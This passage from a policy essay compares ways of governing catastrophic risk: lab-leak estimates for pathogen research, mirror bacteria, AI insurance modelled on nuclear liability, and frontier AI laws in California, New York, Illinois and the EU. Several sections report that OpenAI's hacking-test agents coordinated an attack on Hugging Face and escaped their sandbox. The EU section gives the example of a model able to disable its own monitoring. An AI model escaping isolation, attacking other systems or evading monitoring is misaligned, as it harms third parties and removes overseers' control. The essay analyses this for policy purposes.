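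4 ÷ 2,044 ≈ 0.002, or 0.2 percent per laboratory-year.

They estimated the second probability, the chance of wide spread, at between 5 and 60 percent, using models of how an outbreak grows from one infected person. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a pandemic risk of about 0.01 to 0.1 percent for each year that one laboratory does this work. They assumed that a pandemic would infect roughly a third of humanity and kill between 1 and 60 percent of those infected. They therefore expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

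Fouchier replied in 2015 with a calculation for his own laboratory in Rotterdam. He concluded that workers there would start such an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. The two sides' estimates differed by a factor of between 3 million and 33 million.

| Assumption | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | American high-security laboratories in general | His own, with extra equipment and training |
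| Past infections | Four, from any dangerous agent | None of the American cases involved a virus |
| Precautions after exposure | Outbreak models with a wide range of results | Vaccines, antiviral drugs and quarantine each reduce the risk further |
| Risk per year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Less than 1 in 33 billion |

Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from which past cases count, which is Knight's difficulty with defining a class of similar events. Lipsitch and Inglesby used a broad class containing four infections, none of them influenza. Fouchier was right that an ordinary laboratory working with bacteria is a poor guide to the risk in his own. But a narrower class contains fewer cases, and when it contains no accidents, the record sets only a loose upper limit on the risk. No laboratory has operated long enough to demonstrate a rate close to one accident in 33 billion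 years.

Fouchier reached his figure by multiplying the effects of several precautions. That is valid if the precautions fail independently, as with the separate safety arguments for colliders, but in a laboratory they often don't. A worker who does not notice an exposure will not take the antiviral drug or go into quarantine, so one mistake defeats both precautions. In 2003 and 2004, workers in high-security laboratories caught SARS in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. In the Beijing outbreak, the infection spread to other people and killed one of them.

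The formula that Ord and colleagues applied to colliders shows how little Fouchier's figure can reassure anyone. Suppose that his calculation has a 1-in-100 chance of being seriously wrong, and that in that case the risk is at the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range:

0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million per year.

This is about 33,000 times his estimate, but only a hundredth of the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. Their range also has weaknesses, because it rests on only four infections and takes its 60 percent death rate from people who were ill enough for doctors to test them for bird flu. A strain that spread easily between people might kill a much smaller share of those it infected.

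During the funding pause, the government paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, for a long study of the risks and benefits. Its analysts mostly compared the risks of different experiments, because they lacked good enough data on human error to estimate absolute risks. A funder can use such a comparison to judge which of two projects is more dangerous, but not to decide whether to fund the safer one.

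### Mirror-image bacteria

Scientists have also asked for a halt to experiments aimed at creating mirror bacteria, before anyone could create one. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its proteins from one form and its DNA from the other, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite form for each.

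In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium might be able to infect people, animals and plants without their immune systems recognising it. The viruses and other organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it, so it could spread through the environment with no way to remove it. The scientists asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They thought making one was at least a decade away.

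The group put the burden of proof on whoever wants to build the organism, as some proposals do for AI developers. The definition in the 2024 policy would have required experts to judge whether a disaster was likely, and nobody had any experience of mirror life on which to base that judgment. The case against mirror life still had more support than the case against colliders. Laboratory work had already shown that enzymes and immune cells often fail to deal with mirror-image molecules, whereas no experiment supported any part of the strangelet scenario.

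Stopping work on mirror cells also meant giving up unusually little, because chemists can go on making mirror-image molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs, without making a living cell. Some of the people who signed the warning had been working towards mirror cells, including the biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up a project that had received federal money. It is hard to accuse researchers of misunderstanding the science or wanting to hold back a rival field when they ask for a ban on their own experiments.

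In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms. The American policy of July 2026 went further for research that depends on federal money. It bans seven outcomes, the first of which includes "creation of mirror organisms", according to a footnote. 虎嗅网 reports that no government has passed a law against the research and that scientists disagree about whether the funding ban is wise. A company that used its own money for the work would not break the policy.

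### Private AI companies

None of these reviews covers the training or testing of a frontier AI model at a private company. An institutional review board could review a company's study of how people respond to a chatbot if federal money funded it, but the board's role would be to protect the people in the study. Stanford's panel reviews applicants for Stanford's grants. According to Bernstein and colleagues, Microsoft has run a research ethics programme that considers a wider range of harms since 2013, but the company chose to do so.

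The pathogen policy is more relevant to AI, because AI systems can help to design organisms. A company that takes federal money for life sciences has to check all its research in that field against the policy, including work it pays for itself. The ban would apply if the company proposed to use federal money to build a dangerous virus that an AI model had designed. But the United States Government exempts "purely computational" research, even when it produces designs for new biological agents, unless it involves an institution or person on a list of foreign security concerns. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that officials will set up a group to monitor the combination of AI and biology.

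OpenAI did not need approval from any of these committees before running the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, because the tests involved no human subjects, university grants or biological agents.

A rule modelled on the pathogen policy could have required approval for OpenAI's tests of how well its models could hack. Few people would have predicted that the agents would organise an attack on another company, so a reviewer asked to estimate the chance of this might have called it highly unlikely. A rule based on dangerous abilities would have been easier to apply, because the tests were meant to measure such an ability. The reviewers could then have concentrated on whether the agents were properly isolated.

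The duty to stop and report within 24 hours would have been harder to apply to OpenAI, because researchers must first notice the problem. A virologist can see that an altered virus has killed vaccinated mice, but OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it began.

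## Insurance without loss records: nuclear power in 1957 and AI in 2026

OpenAI needed no committee's approval for its tests, but a company that wants insurance has to satisfy an insurer, which can inspect it, demand precautions or refuse to cover it. Some writers therefore hope that insurers could supervise AI developers. But insurers normally base their prices on past losses, and they had almost no records of losses from nuclear power in 1957 or from advanced AI in 2026.

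### What makes a risk insurable

To set a premium, an insurer has to estimate the cost of claims. Losses should be largely independent of one another, and the insurer must be able to survive the largest possible loss. Leung, Zhang and colleagues add three conditions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026): losses must be accidental, customers must be able to afford the premium, and insurance must not encourage people to cause losses deliberately or take less care because somebody else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard.

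Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies. Each pays a million dollars if the customer suffers a loss, which has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year. The average cost of claims is:

1,000 × 0.01 × 1 million = 10 million dollars a year.

The insurer charges $15,000 per policy and keeps $10 million of its own money in reserve, so it can pay up to $25 million in claims. Whether that is enough depends on whether customers' losses are connected.

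| | Independent losses | Losses that all happen together |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Typical year | $4 million to $16 million | Nothing |
| Chance that claims exceed $25 million | Less than 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Claims in a bad year | Rarely more than $20 million | $1 billion |

The insurer would need another 975 million dollars to be sure of paying when the losses happen together. If investors want 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, each premium rises by nearly 49,000 dollars, while claims average 10,000 dollars a year per policy. Many customers would refuse to pay that much.

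The insurer might not see the problem in its own records either. If all the losses happen together, the insurer has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a claim, and during those years it would look more profitable than an insurer whose customers' losses are independent.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recounts that before the September 11 attacks, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. Business-interruption insurers made a similar mistake about pandemics, but life insurers, who had included epidemics in their models for years, got through Covid fairly well.

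Cristian Trout concludes that insurers do reasonably well with dangers they have recognised but cannot measure precisely, and badly with dangers they have not thought of. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in showing that insurers can manage new risks. But his examples include insurers' worst failures as well as their successes.

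### A guess about reactors

In the 1950s the American government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. While Congress was considering whether to limit the companies' liability for accidents, its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked how much damage an accident could do. Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in a 1957 Atomic Energy Commission study, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as WASH-740.

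Brookhaven estimated that, in the worst case, a reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). In this scenario, the reactor suddenly loses its coolant, and both the emergency cooling and the containment fail.

The Commission took its estimate of the probability of a major accident from a poll of experts, around 1 in a million per year for each reactor. It conceded that nobody knew the true figure and that nobody ever would. Later attempts to calculate it did not settle the question. When Congress asked for an update in 1964, one contractor used the limited operating data to conclude that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate, which combined data with judgment, gave probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion.

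The table shows what an insurer would have to charge each year, before expenses and profit, to cover 7 billion dollars of damage at each probability.

| Probability per reactor per year | Where it comes from | Break-even premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | Operating data, 1960s (an upper limit) | $14 million |
| 1 in 1 million | Poll of experts, 1957 | $7,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | Data and judgment, 1960s, highest figure | $70 |
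| 1 in 10 million billion | Data and judgment, 1960s, lowest figure | Less than a ten-thousandth of a cent |

The 1-in-500 figure may include accidents much less serious than Brookhaven's worst case, so the first premium is probably too high. Even without that figure, the estimates are useless for setting a price. The Commission's staff concluded the same about the second calculation, and the Commission did not publish the update.

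The possible loss was also too large for insurers in 1957, even if it was very unlikely. They formed a pool to share the risk, but it offered only $60 million of liability cover, less than 1 percent of Brookhaven's damage estimate. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a study of liability for AI, finds that the risk-sharing arrangements of the time were too small to reassure investors, who feared claims larger than their companies were worth. Most electricity companies would not build reactors on those terms.

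### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. *2021 Report to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act* (Doane, 2021) lists two aims: to make sure that money would be available to victims, and to remove the deterrent to private investment. The private insurance pool covered the first 60 million dollars of any claims, and the government covered up to 500 million more. The reactor's owner was not liable for claims above the combined 560 million.

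In 1966 Congress made it easier for victims of nuclear accidents to claim compensation. After an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a serious release of radiation that causes substantial harm outside the plant, the operator has to give up most of its legal defences (Congressional Research Service, 2025). It cannot argue that it took reasonable care or that the victim was careless. Victims still have to prove that the accident caused their injuries, but they avoid the arguments about foreseeability that decided the *Wagon Mound* cases. The threshold is so high that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that even the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did not meet it.

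The other major change came in 1975, when Congress began to replace the government's $500 million with money from the industry. Since then, if an accident at one reactor causes more damage than its insurance covers, the owners of all large reactors have to contribute. These contributions are called retrospective premiums because owners pay them only after an accident.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the limits as of July 2025. Each site must carry 500 million dollars of private insurance, and each of the 95 reactors in the scheme can owe up to about 158 million:

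95 × 158 million ≈ 15 billion dollars.

A court can add a surcharge of up to 5 percent of the retrospective premium, which brings the total to a little over 16 billion dollars. If an accident caused 3 billion dollars in damage, the site's insurers would pay the first 500 million and the owners would pay about 26 million for each reactor. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a similar structure for AI, describes the government as the third layer of the nuclear scheme. For large reactors, the government no longer guarantees payment. If the first two layers run out of money, Congress has committed only to deciding whether victims need more help.

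The largest test of the American scheme so far was Three Mile Island. Insurers had 140 million dollars available and began paying evacuated families' living expenses almost at once. The total cost, including a legal dispute that ended in 2003, was about 71 million dollars. This is good evidence that the scheme can pay claims quickly after a moderate accident, but the industry's shared fund has never had to pay for a large one. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has exceeded 10 trillion yen, several times what the American scheme could provide.

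The insurers' pricing was more accurate than one might expect. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers were assuming serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The government's best estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. The insurers may have been partly lucky, since they routinely charge extra when they are uncertain. Their policies also had limits far below the cost of a catastrophe, so they never had to price the worst accidents.

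### Whether the liability cap is a subsidy

Critics call the Act a subsidy because reactor owners do not pay for insurance against damage above the cap. Under the original limits, victims of Brookhaven's worst case would have received about 8 cents for each dollar of property damage. The public bears that risk, as uncompensated victims or as taxpayers, so nuclear electricity looks cheaper than it is.

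Nobody can calculate the subsidy without knowing the probability of an accident whose damages exceed the cap. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million a year per reactor. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000.

The main reply relies on Shavell's point that no company can pay more than it owns, so its liability always has a cap. Without the Act, an electricity company that caused a 10-billion-dollar disaster might go bankrupt and leave its victims with less than the shared fund would pay them. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues on this basis that a cap need not weaken a company's incentive to be careful if the cap is well above what the company could pay and the company must be insured up to it.

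Defenders also point out that the government made money from the fee it charged owners for its layer of cover. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the profit was modest. It is weak evidence that the fee was high enough, since one very large accident could have cost the government many times that profit. The fee also did little for safety, because the government set it by multiplying a reactor's maximum power by a fixed rate, regardless of how careful the owner was.

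The reply about bankruptcy is a convincing defence of the compulsory insurance and the shared fund. It does not show that owners pay the full cost of the risk, because they would not pay it under ordinary liability law either.

The shared fund gave reactor owners a reason to watch one another, because each can owe up to 158 million dollars per reactor for an accident at another owner's plant. After Three Mile Island, they set up an organisation to inspect plants and spread good practice. It once showed a company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission warnings that the company's senior executives had ignored, which led to the executives' dismissal.

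### Exclusions for generative AI

American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because the Price-Anderson scheme covers them. In 2026 insurers began to exclude AI from some policies, but no comparable scheme replaces that cover.

Most of these exclusions concern commercial general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures other people or damages their property. Many insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Their definition of generative AI, quoted in the Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". That includes most AI agents.

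| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Injury and damage from a business's products or finished work |

The descriptions come from Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) and Insure Your Agent's *The AI absolute exclusion decoded*. Each exclusion applies only to losses arising out of generative AI. Suppose a builder uses a chatbot to plan scaffolding, which collapses and hurts a passer-by. With CG 40 47 in the policy, the insurer could refuse to pay. With CG 40 48, it would still have to pay for the injury, but not for a defamatory advertisement the chatbot wrote.

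Before these forms existed, most policies did not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover and dislike it because courts tend to interpret unclear policies in the customer's favour. They had the same problem with computer attacks. After the NotPetya attack of 2017 led to claims on policies written without hacking in mind, the Lloyd's insurance market in London required its members to include or exclude such losses explicitly.

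It is hard to tell how far the AI exclusions have spread. Insurers usually have to file new wording with state regulators, and Alana McMullin, a lawyer who spoke to Insurance Journal, has seen more and more of them file to use the ISO forms. Few public figures show how many filings regulators have approved, and an insurer with approval may still leave the exclusion out of many policies. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. A month later, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) described the ISO form as already widespread. But the country has millions of insured businesses, so a few thousand policies are a small share of the market.

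Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with a list of 55 things that can go wrong with AI. They found that the insurer W. R. Berkley had filed an exclusion that removed coverage for 39 of the 55 from policies covering directors and professional mistakes. They counted only three for the ISO forms, but warned that a court could read those forms much more broadly.

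John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Insurers and policyholders could also dispute whether an exclusion applies when AI is only part of the cause. The builder in the example might argue that the scaffolding collapsed because of a loose bolt.

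### One model and many customers

The industry's best-known explanation for its caution is the problem in the numerical example. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, another large broker, told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company. They can't readily price a mistake by an AI provider that harms many of their customers at once, which Kalinich called "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

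Thousands of businesses now depend on models from a few developers. If an update made one of those models give dangerous advice, an insurer could receive claims from hospitals, accountants and builders in the same week, even though it had deliberately chosen customers in different industries. Leung and colleagues judge that this risk fails three of their six criteria: the losses are not independent, their total has no clear limit, and insurers cannot offer cover at a price customers would pay. They found no product that covers this risk across many policyholders.

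Computer attacks and software failures also hit many businesses at once, and so far insurers have survived them. NotPetya cost insurers about 3 billion dollars, and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost them between 400 million and 1.5 billion in 2024. In the year of NotPetya, American cyber insurers paid out only about a third of what they collected in premiums. This suggests that correlated losses need not make AI uninsurable. However, the insurers had set low limits and excluded the worst events, so the evidence mostly concerns moderate disasters.

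AI agents could also cause correlated losses in a way that ordinary software does not. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found one another and worked together, whereas a faulty program fails separately on each computer.

### Policies that do cover AI

A smaller group of insurers sells policies specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. If a model becomes less accurate than its seller promised, for instance because the world has changed since its training, Munich Re covers the seller's guarantee. Armilla, which began selling AI liability insurance in 2025, offers up to 25 million dollars in cover. AIUC offers up to 50 million and ties its policies to an audit. Other insurers cover false statements by chatbots, copyright claims, or the cost of responding to a faked video of an executive.

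Leung and colleagues found 243 combinations of a product and a danger in which the insurer publicly offered cover, 91 in which it excluded the danger and 127 in which its position was unclear. These numbers suggest that insurers are not simply abandoning AI. But Leung and colleagues counted a danger as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, and they acknowledge that the contracts would probably support fewer cases. The count also doesn't measure how many policies insurers have sold.

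These policies are consistent with Rosanes's report that no "admitted" product replaces the excluded cover. A state licenses an admitted insurer and supervises its policy wording. Much of the specialist insurance comes from Lloyd's and other markets for unusual risks, where the rules are looser and a small business may find it harder to buy cover.

Specialist insurers mostly cover dangers that resemble ordinary accidents. A chatbot that invents a legal citation harms one client at a time, and a court can calculate the damages, so this risk meets all six of Leung and colleagues' criteria. These policies are useful for contained incidents but would help little in a larger loss of control. The least costly scenario that Stix and colleagues could estimate came to about 1.4 billion dollars, 28 times AIUC's limit.

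### Companies that build AI

The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. A builder or an accountant can shop around, buy specialist cover or stop using chatbots. An AI developer can't avoid the risk in that way, and there are too few leading developers for an insurer to pool their losses as it does losses from house fires.

Trout reported in 2025 that AI developers typically carried general liability, cyber, and "errors and omissions" insurance, which covers professional mistakes. Brokers expected these policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen until then. But they almost certainly excluded war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and had low limits per claim. A developer whose AI system locked administrators out of hospitals and ports would therefore probably be uninsured for most of the damage.

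Insurers could not cover a very large disaster of this kind even if they wanted to. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of liability and property insurance in total. All American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital. The $10 trillion loss in the earlier examples is about nine times that amount and would bankrupt the whole industry.

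The largest technology companies can also insure themselves through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive is a convenient way to set money aside, but it is unlikely to press its parent to slow down.

### Compulsory insurance with the state behind it

In his paper on nuclear power, Trout proposes dividing the risk according to what private insurers can bear. He recommends special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap, and it would have to buy insurance. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or, as with extraordinary nuclear occurrences, show that anyone should have foreseen the accident.

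In 2025 Trout suggested how such insurance could work. The law would apply only to the few most advanced developers and only to specified catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about 2 billion dollars of cover without the usual exclusions, and could not buy it from its own captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. Insurers he had spoken to might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. At that rate, 500 million dollars of cover would cost 30 to 50 million a year, whereas a site with one nuclear reactor pays about 1.1 million for the same amount. Trout expects that few insurers would voluntarily sell much more than 500 million. Developers would therefore have to form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers, or the government would have to make insurers form a pool.

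*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the state act as insurer of last resort, paying for disasters that no private insurer can cover. In return, developers would have to pay the government a fee for each training run of a model above a certain size. Size would be measured by "effective compute", the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for improvements in efficiency. Trout prefers this to punitive damages, which other writers have proposed for the same problem.

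If the disaster kills everyone, the government cannot pay either. Trout accepts this. In that case the fee would work as a tax on danger, giving developers a reason to reduce the risk while they still can. Suppose experts put the chance of a 10-trillion-dollar loss from a training run at 1 in 10,000. The fee would be:

10 trillion ÷ 10,000 = 1 billion dollars.

A $50 million precaution that halved the risk would save the developer $500 million in fees. Under ordinary liability, a developer with $100 billion in assets could expect to save at most $5 million, so it would not buy the precaution.

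The government would use the fees to support safety research. Developers would choose projects and contribute money to them, and the government would add more when several developers supported the same project. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project with 4 million dollars from one developer would get nothing extra, while a project with 1 million from each of four developers would end up with 16 million in total. The aim is to fund research that helps the whole industry but that no single company has enough reason to pay for.

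### How to set the fee

Trout proposes that a government agency estimate how bad each disaster would be and take its probability from a regular survey of experts. These would include the developers, who know the most about their own models but have a reason to understate the danger.

To encourage honesty, he would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn a bonus if their answer turns out to be more common than predicted. For example, if 30 percent of the experts say that the chance of a disaster is above 1 in 1,000, but the average prediction was that 15 percent would, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others expect, so answering honestly usually gives an expert the best chance of a bonus.

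This works only if each expert expects most of the others to be honest. Trout therefore wants a large majority of the experts to be independent, and wants developers that coordinate their answers to face heavy fines. The agency could also ignore a developer's own answers when it sets that developer's fee. Each developer would then have little to gain from understating the risk, and might gain from reporting it honestly if this raised its competitors' fees.

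The survey's bonuses reward honest answers, but they depend on what other people answer and not on what happens, so the method cannot correct a false belief that the whole field honestly holds. The fee would also depend heavily on how the agency combined the answers. If nine experts put the probability of a 10-trillion-dollar loss at 1 in a million and one puts it at 1 in 100, the median is 1 in a million, which gives a fee of 10 million dollars. The average is about 1 in 1,000, which gives a fee of 10 billion dollars.

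Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, have raised a similar objection to private AI insurance. They point out that cyber insurers have struggled to tell which companies are safer than others, and that AI would be harder. Trout concedes the difficulty but replies that a government regulator would face it too. Insurers can also make cover conditional on particular precautions, as cyber insurers do with stronger passwords and login checks. Even a crude premium that rises with the size of a company's operations would discourage reckless expansion.

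That reply is fair for private insurance, where inspectors can visit and a policy can list conditions, but it is less convincing for the state scheme. Trout gives the example of asking experts how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of compute. A careful developer and a careless one that used the same amount would pay the same fee. He finds the same fault in the old nuclear fees, which depended on a reactor's power. Setting a separate fee for each developer would avoid this, but the experts would then need to know what precautions each company takes and how well they work.

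The moral hazard objection is that a developer that has paid for protection may take more risks, especially if the government will pay for the damage. Trout answers that governments already rescue victims and important industries after disasters, so developers enjoy some of this protection without paying for it. Charging them should make them more careful, as long as the charge falls when they take precautions. Otherwise, the scheme resembles America's oil spill fund, which is funded mainly by a fixed tax on each barrel. Trout describes funds of that kind as the worst form of insurance for moral hazard and considers them reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

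## How frontier AI laws define catastrophic risk

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that list the dangers the most advanced AI developers must assess. All four include loss of control, although the European Union does so in a code of practice and not in the law's own definition. None of the laws specifies how probable a disaster has to be before a developer must act.

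### The bill that California's governor vetoed

California's first attempt was the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which the legislature passed in August 2024. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, or of at least $500 million in damage from causes such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

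The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that the bill concerned models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His veto message agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but rejected a solution not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also quotes his objection that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security".

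A demand for direct evidence of danger would have ruled out any law of this kind, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Newsom's demand was milder, since researchers can meet it by measuring how quickly AI systems are gaining abilities and projecting the trend. The American rule of 1986 similarly let agencies consider unlikely catastrophes that had credible scientific support.

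Newsom signed a second bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It still covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so it does little to answer his complaint about focusing on the largest models. The main change is that SB 53 drops the vetoed bill's requirement that developers hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

### A danger with a size but no probability

In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. It must also involve a model doing at least one of these things:

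- giving expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

Victims cannot sue under SB 53 itself, but this wording should help someone who sues a developer for negligence. It describes the harm broadly, and several of the English cases depended on how the harm was described. The legislature's findings also mention loss of control as a possible source of catastrophe. If a model escaped and did great damage, its developer could hardly argue that no reasonable person would have foreseen it.

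SB 53 does not define "foreseeable" or "material", so it is unclear how likely a disaster must be to count as a catastrophic risk. A developer might estimate a 1 in 100 million chance that its model will escape and cause a billion dollars in damage, and decide that this risk is immaterial. Nothing in the definition would show that it was wrong.

The two numbers in the definition measure only the size of the harm, and they measure it crudely, since a disaster that kills 51 people is in the same category as human extinction. The phrase "single incident" also leaves out losses of control that happen gradually. If a model carried out a thousand separate thefts of $10 million each, the total would be $10 billion, but each theft would be far below the limit. A prosecutor could argue that the thefts were one incident, and the judge would again have to decide how broadly to describe what happened.

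### What developers must do in California

SB 53's main duties depend on the computing power used to train a model and on the developer's revenue, so they apply even when nobody knows how likely a disaster is. Anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold is a frontier developer, and one with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue is a large frontier developer with additional duties. A company that stays below the threshold avoids these duties even if its model is dangerous, and dangerous models become easier to train with less computing power as training methods improve. The legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the threshold every year.

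A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it handles models it uses only internally. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and must normally send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

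The law requires a large developer to follow its own framework. A company that has promised in its framework to halt training in certain circumstances must therefore do so or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not itself require a halt. A developer that skipped the $50 million precaution in the earlier example would save 50 times the maximum penalty for one violation.

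The law protects employees who assess risks from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. They need less evidence than a court would, and they are protected even if they turn out to be wrong. This protection may be one of the more useful parts of the law, since employees often see warning signs that outsiders cannot.

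### New York and Illinois

The New York Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident from when they know enough for a "reasonable belief" that it has occurred. Penalties rise to 3 million dollars for repeated violations. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies the company and its owners.

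An earlier version of RAISE prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act has no such ban. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the earlier version also required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. That requirement would have been a serious obstacle in cases of loss of control. The amended definition requires only that the risk be foreseeable and material.

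Illinois copied the definition as well. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027, but developers have until 2028 to publish their frameworks. From then on, they must also hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this requirement as new. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result.

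The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act, including the developer's own framework. The audit would catch a company that promised continuous monitoring and never set it up, but not one whose framework allows too much risk, because the Act sets no limit on acceptable risk.

### Systemic risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses the term "systemic risk" for a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread widely and has a significant impact on the European market. The impact may come from a model's reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth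 of the American threshold.

Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The details of these duties are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The Act's definition of systemic risk does not mention loss of control, but its introductory recitals refer to unintended problems in controlling a model.

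The European Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which it describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Under SB 53, a developer might conclude that loss of control was not a foreseeable and material risk of its model, but a signatory of the Code has to analyse the possibility anyway.

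For this analysis, the company writes scenarios of how people might lose control of the model, tests it for relevant abilities and tendencies, and estimates, in numbers or words, how likely and how severe the harm would be. The scenarios do not provide a reliable probability.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria that it has chosen and justified in advance. It must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, and leave a safety margin. For example, a company might decide that a model is unacceptably dangerous if it can disable its own monitoring in half of a set of tests. To allow for errors in the tests, the company could treat a model that succeeds in only a quarter of them as unacceptable too. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must act before continuing, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

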